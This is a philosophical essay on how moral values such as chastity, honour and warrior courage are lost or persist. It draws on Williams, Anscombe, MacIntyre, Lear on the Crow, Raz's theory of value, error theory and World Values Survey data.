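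The first premise is the easiest to doubt. According to The Observer (2011), a student newspaper, Williams held that a traditional society's concepts very probably have false implications that its members haven't noticed. If so, perhaps they never knew anything by applying those concepts. For example, no villager ever knew that her neighbour was a witch, however carefully the village used the word, because a witch has magical powers and the neighbour had none.

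Moore answers with an analogy from geometry. People long believed, wrongly, that physical space obeyed Euclid's axioms. Yet anyone who had proved that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to two right angles knew that they did. People were mistaken about what the concepts could be used for. The premise therefore has to be tested one concept at a time, by asking whether the concept is more like "witch" or "triangle". Chastity could be like either. If "unchaste" means "disobedient to God's law about sex", an atheist must deny that the villager had this knowledge. If it means a failure to govern desire in ways her community understood, she may well have had it.

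Another objection draws on Williams's own book on Descartes, which argues that if two people both have knowledge, there must be a possible account that places them in the same world and explains how both are right. Giving such an account means standing back from both people's judgements, which is a form of reflection, so it seems that real knowledge can always survive reflection. Moore replies that one can recognise knowledge without sharing it. A historian can explain why the villager was right to call her neighbour unchaste by mentioning the word, without using it to make a judgement of their own.

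Moore compares this with tense. Before 1969 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't know it ourselves, because we no longer share their position in time. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. We can still say the old sentence and be wrong, whereas people who have lost a thick concept can't sincerely use it at all. We can also say that nobody had walked on the moon *before 1969*, which comes close to what people used to know. Moore rejected Williams's doctrine in 1991 but later defended it in part. In *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection* (2024) he defends it again, treating ethical knowledge as knowledge from an ethical point of view.

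### What stops people from going back

It is less obvious what stops people from returning to chastity than what stops them from returning to 1968. Moore is more sceptical about this part of the doctrine, though he offers some support for it. Mathematicians could abandon Euclid's concepts and later revive them for purely theoretical use, because using them commits nobody to any course of action. Using a thick concept does commit people to acting in certain ways. Suppose a society divides people into two kinds, believing that the division matches a genetic difference, and then discovers that no such difference exists. To start using the division again, its members would need confidence in a distinction they now regard as arbitrary. They might regain that confidence, but only if they forgot why they had given up the distinction.

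The example is convincing partly because the society had only one reason for its distinction. Most old values had several reasons behind them, so someone who gives up the religious case for chastity may still admire it as self-control. People can also reflect on a concept and keep it, as Christian theologians have done with chastity for centuries.

The obstacle also depends on how people lost the concept. Willard, in *The Disappearance of Moral Knowledge*, argues that moral knowledge ceased to be available as a public resource mainly because of social forces, not because of any good argument or discovery. If he is right, people could recover it without forgetting anything they had found out, but they would still need institutions willing to teach it.

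### Words that outlive their background

The villager's descendants know that they have stopped judging people by chastity. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe described a loss that is harder to notice, in which people keep using a word after it has stopped making sense. Her main example was the moral "ought", which seems to bind people whatever they want. She traced this sense of the word to the idea of ethics as divine law. People who stopped believing in a lawgiver kept the feeling of being bound, as if they had abolished and forgotten criminal courts but still called one another criminals. She suggested that philosophers replace "morally wrong" with more specific words such as "unjust", "untruthful" and "unchaste". Williams later used chastity as an example of a concept that people had lost, which makes "unchaste" a doubtful replacement.

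Alasdair MacIntyre extended the diagnosis to nearly all moral language in *After Virtue* (1981). He asks the reader to imagine that the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Mobs burn laboratories, and a new government stops the teaching of science. Later generations try to revive it from charred pages and half-surviving articles. Children learn bits of the periodic table by heart, and adults debate relativity and phlogiston, though nobody has the knowledge needed to understand these words. MacIntyre thinks people today use moral words in much the same way.

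The scheme that MacIntyre thinks has been lost came from Aristotle. It described human beings as they are, human beings as they would be if they fulfilled their purpose, and the virtues and rules that lead from the first state to the second. Early modern thinkers discarded the idea of a human purpose but kept the rules and the untaught human nature that the rules were meant to correct. MacIntyre argues that their attempts to derive the rules from that nature were bound to fail.

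One of MacIntyre's illustrations is the Polynesian taboo. When Captain Cook's sailors asked why men and women could not eat together, people told them it was taboo but could explain little more, perhaps because they no longer knew. King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819, and MacIntyre takes the ease with which he did it as a sign that they had lost their meaning. But some Hawaiians evidently still thought the taboos worth defending. A rival chief, Kekuaokalani, took up arms for the old religion that year, and hundreds of people died in the battle that defeated him.

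MacIntyre's main evidence about modern societies is that their moral arguments never end. The two sides in a dispute over war or abortion argue from premises about rights, justice or welfare that have no common measure. This shows that they disagree deeply, but not that they have stopped understanding what they are saying. Strimling and his colleagues found that people on opposite sides of an issue mostly agree about which arguments support which side, something the adults in MacIntyre's story could hardly do when arguing about relativity and phlogiston.

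James Conant's *Nietzsche, Kierkegaard and Anscombe on Moral Unintelligibility* discusses earlier versions of the same charge, that certain concepts still seem intelligible but no longer are. The charge is hard to prove because the people it concerns will sincerely say that they understand the concepts.

In *Losing Your Concepts* (1988), the American philosopher Cora Diamond argued that having a concept involves more than being able to identify what it applies to. A biologist can identify members of our species, but having the concept of a human being also means taking part in a life where being human matters, as people do when they name a baby or bury a stranger. In *Animals*, Crary explains a related idea that recurs in Diamond's work, that competent speakers need a sense of which similarities between situations are important.

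This suggests how to tell a lost concept from a changed one. Speakers who have changed a concept can apply it to a new case and explain what that case has in common with the old ones, as bystanders did with privacy when they objected to Google Glass. If the concept has been lost, speakers can list the standard examples but have to guess about anything else. Most people today know that gentlemen fought over insults, but would have to guess whether a gentleman could honourably refuse to fight his tailor. A historian of duelling could answer, and perhaps explain why, but would not feel disgraced by a colleague's insult, so by Diamond's standard even the historian has only part of the concept.

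### Honour and dignity

In *On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor* (1970), the sociologist Peter Berger argued that honour had become about as outdated as chastity. People who still cared about either seemed like leftovers from an earlier age, and a man who said he had lost his honour was more likely to amuse his listeners than to win their sympathy. Berger thought dignity had replaced honour. People have honour through a social role, such as knight or father, but they have dignity as human beings, whatever their role.

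Berger's *Modern Identity* explains why people might find the older idea hard to grasp. In societies with stable institutions, people took their roles to be their true selves. When a man put on a ceremonial mask, it was his true self rather than a disguise. Berger also tells a story about the opera, where the Empress Eugénie, whom he calls upstart royalty, glanced behind her before she sat down, while Queen Victoria sat without looking because she knew the chair would be there.

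Modern people move between places, jobs and circles that treat them differently. Berger thinks this forces them to reflect on who they are, and that they come to see their roles as masks over a real self. An insult to the role then no longer feels like an insult to the person. An office worker who is called a disgrace to his company can fall back on who he is at home, but an officer of 1800 who was called a disgrace to his regiment had no other identity to fall back on. If this is right, the reflection that undermines honour comes more from living among people who disagree than from new discoveries.

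Whether dignity replaced honour or is a new version of it depends on the definition of honour. Appiah defines it broadly, as an entitlement to respect, which includes dignity. Stewart's *What Is Honor?* defines personal honour more narrowly, as a right to be respected as an equal that people lose if they don't follow a code. On the usual modern view, nobody can lose their dignity, and a convicted murderer has as much of it as anyone else. *Honor Lost Altogether* (2019), an essay in the Christian magazine Tabletalk, complains that dignity, unlike honour, requires no moral virtues. So dignity is not the same as Stewart's kind of honour, and people who moved from one to the other gave up the idea that they could forfeit their right to respect.

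Calling honour "obsolete" is still too strong. Berger pointed out that American law gave no weight to motives of honour, but German law still makes insult a crime. Whitman's *Enforcing Civility and Respect* traces that law to the social hierarchies of earlier centuries and places it between honour and human dignity. The political theorist Sharon Krause, in a book discussed by the Hoover Institution, argues that democracy brought a new form of honour, one that incorporates equal dignity and draws on lasting human capacities such as pride and principled ambition.

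The writer James Bowman is gloomier, and thinks the word has virtually disappeared from people's working vocabulary, according to The New York Sun's *The Meaning of Honor*. But cadets at the American military academy at West Point live under an honour code and can lose their place for breaking it. They can also apply it to new cases, and have no trouble deciding whether it forbids copying a classmate's computer file. Society as a whole no longer uses a concept of honour, but Berger expected people to rediscover it if they came to feel at home in institutions again, although not in the form of the old codes.

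### The Crow after the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a more sudden loss in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow, a people of the northern Plains, hunted buffalo and fought their neighbours for hunting grounds until the United States pressed them to settle on a reservation in the late nineteenth century. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "After this nothing happened." Lear asks what it would mean for this to be literally true.

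A Crow warrior won the highest honour by counting coups. One way to do this was to plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy, after which he had to hold that line or die. According to Lear, the practice met a need of nomadic hunters, whose territory moved with them and who had to make rivals recognise its shifting boundary. Once warfare between tribes had ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but no boundary depended on it and no enemy would test it. "Nothing can count as counting coups," Lear writes. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, repeats Lear's comparison with a restaurant. After the last buffalo has died, a customer can still order a buffalo burger but can't get one, whereas if restaurants no longer exist, he can't even order.

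The loss also affected people who had never fought. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Taylor cites the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow early in the twentieth century and reported that girls took their names from famous men's exploits, that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and that the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. A violinist whose profession disappeared could still be a good parent by ordinary standards, but a Crow father had been expected to teach his sons to be warriors.

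Lear doesn't conclude that the Crow lost courage. As a boy, Plenty Coups had reported a dream that seemed to foretell the end of the old life. In it, the chickadee, a bird known for listening to others and learning from them, pointed to a way of surviving. Guided by the dream, he led the Crow to ally with the United States, take up farming and send young people to school. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, a hope for a future good that people don't yet have the concepts to understand. Acting on this hope without false comfort takes courage, but a thinner kind than the warrior's, since it isn't tied to coup-sticks and battlefields.

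It is debatable whether this is the old value in a new form. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull, who came from a similar warrior culture, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Taylor sides with Plenty Coups, judging that he saw the situation more clearly, and notes that his delegations to Washington helped the Crow keep control of large territories. But keeping the land shows good judgement, not necessarily courage, since a timid man with the same judgement might have followed the same policy. The better evidence of continuity is that the Crow reached the new standard through a dream and a bird that already had authority among them. If they had simply borrowed the settlers' idea of courage, it would be more natural to say the old value had been replaced.

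The historical evidence for Lear's argument is also ambiguous. Plenty Coups told his story to Frank Linderman, a white trapper and writer, who relied on interpreters and sign language. His remark that nothing happened was followed by "There was little singing anywhere," a sentence quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Discoveries* (2006). That sounds like grief, the reading Lear sets aside. Linderman also recorded that the chief refused to talk about his life after the buffalo had gone, so the remark that nothing happened may have been his way of ending the story. A good deal did happen, including the delegations, the schools and the fight over land, all of which Plenty Coups evidently thought important. Lear defends his reading by saying that he is exploring what the words could mean, without claiming to know what Plenty Coups had in mind. That is a legitimate philosophical approach, but it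 means the Crow case illustrates how a concept could be lost and is only weak evidence that one was.

A later episode makes the Crow case even harder for Lear to explain. During the Second World War a Crow soldier, Joe Medicine Crow, fought a German hand to hand, took his weapon, led a war party and drove off horses belonging to SS officers. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking of war honours, but when he described his deeds at home, the elders recognised the four kinds of coup that a man needed to become a war chief. They could apply the concept to a modern European war some sixty years after the last intertribal raids, so they had lost the occasions for using it but not the concept itself. Lear could fairly answer that no Crow boundary was at stake in Germany, and that the old practice had therefore lost its original point. Even so, courage in battle had kept a meaning that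 the Crow recognised as their own.

### Why people cannot simply decide to resume

People can usually take up a disused value again when they need it. A family that has not had to save money for years can become thrifty again immediately. In de Wildt and van de Poel's simulation, a single agent can restore a forgotten value as soon as the problem it addresses becomes severe enough.

A value is hard to revive once its concept is lost, for two reasons. First, someone who has stopped believing that an insult can destroy a man can't believe it again just because it would be useful, and until she does, her talk of honour will be a kind of acting. Second, many thick concepts depend on other people sharing them. A man who challenges a colleague to a duel today may be sincere, but the colleague will laugh or call the police, and nothing either of them does will count as satisfaction.

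Despite both obstacles, people can still describe the value, as they do in accurate histories of duelling and good novels about it. The loss is also not final as long as some group still lives by the concept, because an outsider can learn it by joining them, as a convert to Catholicism may learn chastity. Joe Medicine Crow could count coups in 1945 because men who had grown up among the old warriors were there to judge what he had done. If his people had known about coups only from Linderman's book, they could have checked his deeds against the list, but he probably would not have been a war chief.

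## Whether a value can cease to be valid

A historian can establish that British gentlemen once risked their lives over insults, and that nobody in Britain now lives by their idea of honour. This does not show that the idea has stopped being worth living by, because people can neglect something good. If everyone in a country took to lying and thought nothing of it, most philosophers would say that its people were wrong about honesty, not that honesty had stopped mattering there. A value would end only if it stopped giving anyone a reason to act, and whether that can happen depends on what makes something valuable.

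### Desires, objective values and justified beliefs

Van de Poel compares desire-based and realist theories of value. According to desire-based theories, things are valuable because people desire them, which makes it easy to explain how people know what is valuable and why they care about it. According to realist theories, things are valuable regardless of what anyone thinks or wants.

On the simplest desire-based theory, chastity stops being a value when the last person who wants people to be chaste stops wanting it, so a value loses its validity as soon as it loses its last adherent. Few philosophers accept this version, because it would make cruelty valuable in any society that wanted it. Most appeal instead to the desires people would have if they were fully informed, or to their desires about what to desire, as when a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't. On these versions,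 honesty could still be valuable in a society that had stopped caring about it, as long as its members would want to be honest if they understood what their lying was doing to them.

Van de Poel also discusses the philosopher Graham Oddie's idea that people who care about one another adjust their desires to each other's, so that a group may come to want the same things. Suppose Ann's desire for a strict code of honour is 0 out of 10 and Ben's is 10, and in each round both move halfway towards the other. They meet at 5. But if Ben cares only about himself, he stays at 10 while Ann moves to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and eventually 10. Oddie saw that a single egoist can bring a whole group to share his desire in this way, and concluded that some part of value can't be reduced to desire. The example is also a reason not to treat the end of a shared desire as the end of a value, since the desire may have ended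 only because one egoist never had it.

Van de Poel gives two reasons why realists would rule out value change. Many of them are mainly interested in intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its intrinsic properties, and he says that such properties cannot change. Many also think of values as universal and unchanging, rather like Plato's forms. The first reason is weak, because intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its relations to other things, can change. An apple's firmness is intrinsic, but it disappears when the apple rots. Most realists think instead that the connection between facts and values cannot change, so that any two apples that were exactly alike would be equally good. Philosophers call this supervenience, and it too is open to dispute. *The Irrelevance of Supervenience*, a 2025 chapter, discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that if any supervenience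 thesis is true, it isn't one we now have access to.

A realist who accepts supervenience can still hold that a specific value stops being valid when circumstances change, as chastity would if contraception had removed the only reason for it. A more general principle, such as "people shouldn't have children they can't care for", would be as valid as before.

Valuing something for its own sake does not make its value permanent. Langton (2007) starts from Korsgaard's point that philosophers confuse two distinctions, one between ends and means and the other between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. A widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake, although its value comes from the marriage. If moral values can likewise depend on a source, they could end when that source does. Van de Poel notes that the philosopher Miles Tucker disagrees and thinks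 that such values, if they are real, are intrinsic.

Van de Poel suggests a middle course, in which values are beliefs about what is good, and they change when the beliefs people are justified in holding change. New experience can then change values, since people may learn from living with a technology that something they hadn't considered matters, even if what matters objectively hasn't changed. He points out that the practical effect may be much the same as if it had, because people can only design and govern by what they have most reason to believe.

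The suggestion works better for gaining values than for losing them. People can lose a justification by learning that they were wrong, but also by forgetting their evidence. Suppose a town learned to value caution from a fire, and after two centuries nobody remembers the fire or has any other reason to be careful. The townspeople's belief in caution is no longer justified, so on this account caution would have stopped being a value for them. But it seems more natural to say that they have forgotten something true.

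### Values that people stop seeing

The German philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann thought that values remain valid even when they seem to be lost. In *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–16), Scheler argued that people grasp values through feeling, much as they grasp colours through sight, and that values don't depend on the things that have them. When someone paints a red ball blue, red does not turn into blue. Similarly, Scheler thought, the value of friendship is unaffected when a friend turns out to be false. Presumably it would also be unaffected if nobody had any friends.

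Hartmann added in his *Ethics* (1926) that human attention is too narrow to take in all values at once. When a society begins to notice one value, it tends to lose sight of another. A value still holds when people can't see it, as a theorem holds for people who lack the training to follow the proof.

Scheler also tried to explain why people become blind to values. He used the French word *ressentiment* for the lasting bitterness of people who cannot attain something and cannot admit it. Unlike the fox in the fable, who says only that the grapes are sour, someone full of *ressentiment* decides that sweetness itself is bad.

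These ideas fit the experience of moral reformers, who usually feel that they are discovering something rather than inventing it. But it is hard to see how anyone could know whether a society had gone blind to a value or had corrected a mistake. Colour-blind people can check that others, asked separately, sort the same cards in the same way, and a physicist can measure the light. Neither side has a test like that if a Victorian accuses us of being blind to purity and we accuse the Victorian of being blind to women's sexual autonomy. We can only argue about whether purity and autonomy matter, and the comparison with sight does not help settle that argument.

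*Ressentiment* doesn't help much, because anyone can accuse an opponent of it. Nietzsche used the idea to attack Christian morality, and Scheler later used it to defend Christian love and attack modern humanitarianism.

Bernard Williams raised a related objection against the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who also believed in objective moral truths. According to a review in Standpoint, Williams argued that Nagel could not explain why, for most of history, people did not accept the moral beliefs he thought correct. Realists can reply that for most of history people didn't know about germs either. The comparison has some force, but we can explain that people didn't know about germs because they lacked microscopes, and how using microscopes corrected their beliefs. Realists need a comparable explanation for slavery or the subjection of women, and it has to do more than list the people who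 disagreed with them.

Even if a forgotten value is still valid, that may make little difference to anyone. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) argues that moral language often expresses truths that hold independently of our minds, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) replies that knowing the fact that we ought to do something does not settle whether to do it. If he is right, someone could discover that the duellists' honour is still a real value and reasonably ask why that should affect how she lives.

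### Raz on values that begin but need not end

In Scheler and Hartmann's view, values have always existed. This is hard to believe of values that depend on human inventions, such as the excellence of a string quartet. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) proposed that many values have a beginning but none of them needs to end.

The theory has two parts. According to the special social dependence thesis, certain values can't exist unless "there are (or were) social practices" that sustain them. The general thesis is that nearly all other values depend on values of that kind.

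Raz defines a sustaining practice loosely. People sustain a value if they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they openly believe that behaving this way is worthwhile. They can do this even if they badly misunderstand the value. For example, villagers might feed every stranger because they believe any stranger could be a god in disguise. They would be wrong about the gods, but they could still sustain the value of hospitality because they would act much like people who saw its worth. Raz therefore doesn't have to specify how well people must understand a value to sustain it. Under this definition, a society can also sustain a general value such as freedom through more specific ones such as the rule of law, even if its members have no concept of freedom, and later generations can reinterpret the values they inherit.

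A practice is necessary but not sufficient for such a value to exist. People can build an elaborate practice around something worthless or evil, and only argument can show whether they have. For this reason Raz denies that he is a relativist. Practices also create bad things, since the customs that make close friendship possible make betrayal possible too. He also denies that such values are mere conventions. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because people think they do, but nobody thinks that other people's admiration makes lilies beautiful.

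The words "or were" in the special thesis imply that a value can outlast the practice it needed to arise. Raz's example is Greek tragedy. Neither the art form nor its particular kind of excellence existed before the Greeks developed the practices that produced them. Those practices have long since gone, but he thinks the excellence still exists. People can know such a value from records alone, or forget it and rediscover it. Once it exists, he says, it need never be lost again "except accidentally".

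He defends the first half of this asymmetry by appealing to how people already think. It would be odd to say that the excellence of Jewish humour existed before the Jewish people, or that Haydn discovered a quality in the string quartet that everyone before him had missed. The theory also helps explain how people know about values, since they learn about them by taking part in practices or reading about those practices.

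The second half is harder to defend. A little over thirty Greek tragedies survive, and people still read, teach and perform them. These activities look like a sustaining practice of their own, so Greek tragedy doesn't show that a value can last without one. If every play and every description of a play had perished, nobody could learn what made a Greek tragedy good. Raz doesn't explain what he meant by an accidental loss, but perhaps it was this. If so, cultural values can disappear after all, and whether they do depends on whether records of them survive.

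Raz's own reasoning raises another difficulty. He says that cultural values need practices because nobody could achieve them otherwise, and that a value exists only if something can have it. Someone today could still write a tragedy in the Greek manner. But if Lear is right that nothing can now count as counting coups, the excellence of a Crow warrior is no longer possible, and by Raz's reasoning it should no longer exist. Raz could say that a value need only have been possible once. He would then need to explain why it must be possible at the start but not later.

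Raz allows that values can change. A variant of an established form may catch on and set the standard for a new form, or one of several equally good interpretations may become generally accepted and shift the practice. The early Victorian novel became the mid-Victorian novel in some such way. He also observes that revolutionaries often abandon familiar values for a vision that rarely comes true as intended, because new forms of the good take time and much repetition to settle. The old standard need not become invalid through such changes, since a critic can still judge an early Victorian novel by it.

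He makes a similar point about standards that conflict. Features that make a church a good Byzantine church would make it a bad Gothic one, but a Byzantine church and a Gothic church can both be good without contradiction, because people judge each as a building of its own kind. So if a society adopts a new form of marriage that is incompatible with the old one, that doesn't show that the old form was worthless or has become so.

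### How far the theory covers moral values

Most of Raz's examples come from art and personal relationships, and he exempts four classes of value from the special thesis:

| Exempt from the special thesis | Raz's reason or example |
|---|---|
| Pure pleasures of the senses | A sensation can be pleasant without any practice |
| The beauty of nature | Sunsets were beautiful before anyone had the concepts to appreciate them |
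| Many values that enable people to pursue other values, such as freedom | People can be free without anyone realising it |
| The value of people, and of other beings who can value things | Who counts does not depend on custom |

Raz says moral values often belong to the last two classes. Justice, for example, is partly an enabling value, because injustice denies people things worth having. It is also part of good relationships, which do depend on practices. But justice needs no practice when it is understood as a condition in which nobody treats a person unjustly. Raz thinks there is little reason to assign dates to such values, and that we think of them as timeless.

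Moral values such as freedom still depend on social practices for their point. Freedom matters because it lets people pursue things worth pursuing, and most of those things exist only because of some practice. If there were nothing worthwhile to do, freedom would be pointless. On Raz's account, a moral value could therefore become pointless without ceasing to be a value, though this would take a far greater loss than the disappearance of any one way of life.

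The exemption is reasonable, since it would be monstrous to say that cruelty to slaves became bad only when someone started a practice of objecting to it. But it leaves the theory explaining least about the values people most want to know about. It also brings back the problem that troubled Scheler and Hartmann. Raz can explain how people know what makes an opera good through the practice of opera. But if justice is timeless, practices can give people concepts for thinking about it without explaining why those concepts are accurate.

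The theory applies better to moral values that belong to a particular way of life, such as chastity, a duellist's honour or a warrior's courage. As with opera, nobody can achieve these values without some idea of what they are. They would have arisen with their practices and, if they were ever genuine, would have outlasted them. So for Raz, moral values are either timeless or able to outlive the people who honour them, and a society cannot end a value by abandoning it.

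### Three critics

Robert Pippin asked how many people it takes to sustain a value. *The Problem of Value Pluralism in Aesthetic Politics*, an essay on the debate, quotes his example of a cult of two people who begin to treat animals as the moral equals of persons. Pippin wondered whether two people, or even one, would be enough for a new value to come into existence. The example is badly chosen, because the standing of persons and other valuers is in one of Raz's exempt classes, and a cult could neither create nor abolish it. But the question is a good one if the two people invent an art form or a code of honour instead. If two people are enough, and values last, the world contains a huge number of permanent values that a handful of people once practised for a few years.

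Pippin also stressed that values are reasons for action, and that appealing to them should help explain what people do. Appealing to a value that nobody acts on explains nothing. Raz had already granted something close to this in saying that a thing's value has no influence on the world unless someone recognises it. He would call an unrecognised value unfulfilled, but Pippin's point raises the question of what remains of such a value.

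Pippin also did not think that letting both sides be right would settle the most important conflicts. A town can have both a Byzantine church and a Gothic one, but a husband either has authority over his wife or he doesn't. Pippin concluded that such disputes are fundamentally struggles for power. Domazet (2009), in *On What Value, My Lord?*, reports that Raz agreed at least that political philosophy cannot resolve deep social divisions.

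In *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, Korsgaard (2003) argues that humanity, not social practice, is the ultimate source of value. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, examines her main argument for this, which she takes from Kant. One can ask what makes any good thing good, and then ask the same about whatever condition the answer names. Korsgaard thinks these questions end only with the power of rational choice, which must therefore be valuable unconditionally. The last step is doubtful, because a source needn't have what it confers. For example, an unmarried registrar can marry people. Korsgaard re-examined the argument in *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021).

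If she is right, one value cannot lapse while there are people, and the rest depend on what people can rationally choose. Not everyone who bases value on valuing would agree about that one value. Constructivists think that a thing's value must follow from the standpoint of a creature that already values things. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, explains that they divide into followers of Kant and followers of Hume, who disagree about whether we can learn anything substantial about what is valuable from practical reasoning as such. If we can't, as the Humeans think, any value could end once it no longer followed from what anyone cared about.

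Williams's objection bears most directly on whether values can be lost. As Domazet presents it, Williams did not understand what it meant for a value to exist. Raz had specified what brings a value into existence but not what keeps it in existence. Raz had also said that a value, once it exists, "bears on everything, without restriction." Williams applied this to the liberal political values that emerged in the eighteenth century. If they bear on everything, medieval societies were at fault for failing to honour them, and it is puzzling that nobody noticed them earlier. Williams thought Raz could have made his points about history without saying that values exist at all.

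Distinguishing when a value begins from what it applies to resolves part of the puzzle. A parliament, for example, can pass a law this year that covers what people did ten years ago. But people usually think such laws are unfair, and it seems equally unfair to blame a medieval king for ignoring a value that nobody had yet created.

In *The Practice of Value – Reply*, Raz (2007) called his lectures a first attempt at the subject and answered his critics by theme. According to Domazet, Raz denied that liberal values bear on everything. He held that they are political values that apply only in certain political contexts, and that there is no sense in debating them with King Arthur or a medieval pope. Domazet concludes that Raz and Williams effectively agree on political values.

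The reply avoids the unfairness, but it weakens the claim that values last. If liberal values apply only in certain political contexts, and those contexts disappear, the values will no longer apply to anyone. Raz could insist that they still exist, but people living then would find it hard to distinguish them from values that had ceased to be valid.

### Whether any moral value was ever valid

Moral error theorists think that no moral value could lose its validity, because none ever had any. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He argued that people who make moral judgements claim to report objective requirements that bind everyone regardless of their desires. He thought such requirements would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. He also thought that differences in how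 people live explain moral disagreement better than differences in how well they perceive values. He concluded that there are no objective values, and that moral judgements are false insofar as they include the claim that there are.

A person can also be an error theorist about a single value. Most people today would say that ritual purity rules they don't share never really obligated those who kept them. If the same is true of a value that has disappeared, its disappearance corrected a mistake.

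Error theorists disagree about what to do next. Abolitionists would give up moral thought altogether. Ian Hinckfuss argued in *The Moral Society* (1987) that morality supports elitism and authoritarian rule and makes conflicts harder to settle, because each side thinks it is morally right and sees compromise as a kind of betrayal. Joel Marks, once a committed Kantian, came to think he could do without moral beliefs and be guided by what he wanted after careful reflection, including that animals not suffer.

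In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Richard Joyce proposes keeping morality as a useful fiction. He compares it to telling oneself that one *must* do fifty sit-ups. The exact number doesn't matter, but someone who dwells on that will soon do fewer. Similarly, a person who thinks of stealing as simply wrong is less likely to talk herself into it than someone who weighs her long-term interests each time. She can accept that morality is a fiction when discussing philosophy and still think in moral terms in everyday life.

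The dispute depends largely on facts about people. Joyce's proposal works only if a pretence can still influence people when they are tempted, which is when they have most reason to remember that it is a pretence. The abolitionists need people to stay considerate once they no longer think they have to be, and their only evidence for this is individual cases like Marks's. They also have to show that moral belief is what makes conflicts so bitter, since people fight over land and money too.

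If the abolitionists persuaded everyone, a society would lose all its moral values in every descriptive sense. People would first give them up as private convictions and public standards, and might eventually stop understanding them. A society persuaded by Joyce would keep the values as public standards. By Rescher's test, its members would even still hold them, since they would go on making sacrifices for them.

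### The duellist's honour

Suppose that nobody anywhere still thinks a gentleman should risk his life over an insult. Whether this kind of honour has ceased to be valid depends on the theory:

| Theory | In 1800 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Values depend on what people actually desire | Valid | No longer valid |
| Values depend on what informed people would desire | Valid only if informed gentlemen would still have wanted it | Almost certainly not valid |
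| Values are justified beliefs | Valid if gentlemen had good grounds for their belief | Not valid, since nobody has such grounds |
| Scheler and Hartmann: values are timeless | Valid if the duellists saw a real value | As valid as it was then, though nobody sees it |
| Raz: values need a practice only to arise | Valid if duelling had a real excellence | Still a value, but one that nobody can now achieve |
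| Korsgaard: value comes from humanity | Valid only if people could rationally choose it and still respect one another's humanity | The same test applies |
| Error theory | Not valid | Not valid |

Williams's view doesn't fit into the table. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* he argued that if nobody today could adopt an outlook without losing touch with reality, the question of whether it is right doesn't really arise. People can study a duellist's honour without having to accept or reject it as an option for themselves.

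Scheler and Hartmann could also say that the duellists saw a real value but misapplied it. Most people still admire someone who would rather die than betray a friend, and so recognise that some things matter more than staying alive. Perhaps the duellists saw this more clearly than we do and were wrong only to think that answering an insult was one of those things.

A gentleman who refused a challenge to a duel in 1800 could lose his friends and, if he was an officer, his career. Even an error theorist can agree that nobody has that reason to fight today. Philosophers still disagree about whether he also had a reason to fight that didn't depend on how others would treat him if he refused.

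## What surveys and historical texts show about loss and persistence

Surveys and historical texts provide much evidence about loss of adherence and loss of standing, but little about loss of concept and none about loss of validity. Surveys mostly measure adherence, because interviewers usually ask people their own opinions. Books and anthropologists' descriptions of how a people lives are better evidence of a value's public standing.

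### Answers from 76 countries

The World Values Survey began in 1981. Every few years its teams interview a new sample of adults in each participating country, so it follows countries rather than individuals. Seventy-six countries took part more than once between 1981 and 2022, with about 406,000 respondents in all. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds.

National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew most, by 141 per cent, on whether homosexuality is justifiable. It grew by 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. The main gap is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it widened more slowly in the later survey rounds.

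A value can fade in one country without being at risk worldwide. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality for children to learn fell from 39 per cent in the country's first survey round to 18 per cent in its most recent. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32 to 49 per cent between the country's first and most recent rounds.

Even the Australian figures don't show that many people abandoned obedience. Respondents can choose at most five qualities from a list, so parents who want an obedient child will leave obedience out if five other qualities matter more to them. Their answers therefore can't be used to distinguish demotion from loss of adherence. The questions about what is justifiable don't force such a choice, but they concern conduct rather than values. Someone who thinks divorce is justifiable may value fidelity as much as her grandparents did but doubt that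 an unhappy couple should stay together.

Growing differences between countries don't rule out the eventual loss of a value worldwide. Once a value had disappeared everywhere, questions about it would get the same answer in every country, but if some countries gave it up before others, the differences would grow first and shrink later. On the questions where countries diverged most, average opinion in Africa and Asia stayed fairly stable while it moved on the other continents. This difference could last, or Africa and Asia could make the same change later. Opinion on obedience is better evidence that countries are changing in different ways, because it moved in opposite directions in Australia and Pakistan.

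The gap in acceptance of homosexuality between Canada and Hong Kong widened between 2000 and 2020, even though income per person roughly doubled in both, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. If prosperity changes values in the way Inglehart proposed, its effect is stronger in some regions than in others.

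Countries near one another have meanwhile become more alike. This fits poorly with Hanson's view that a single elite culture has come to dominate the world's nations. He could reply that elites are converging and the survey covers ordinary people, but he would then need to explain why the elites' values have spread so unevenly.

The survey's main limitation is that its forty questions are ones researchers already thought worth asking in 1981. None of them covers a value that had vanished by then, such as a gentleman's readiness to fight over an insult, so the survey cannot record its absence, even with a larger sample.

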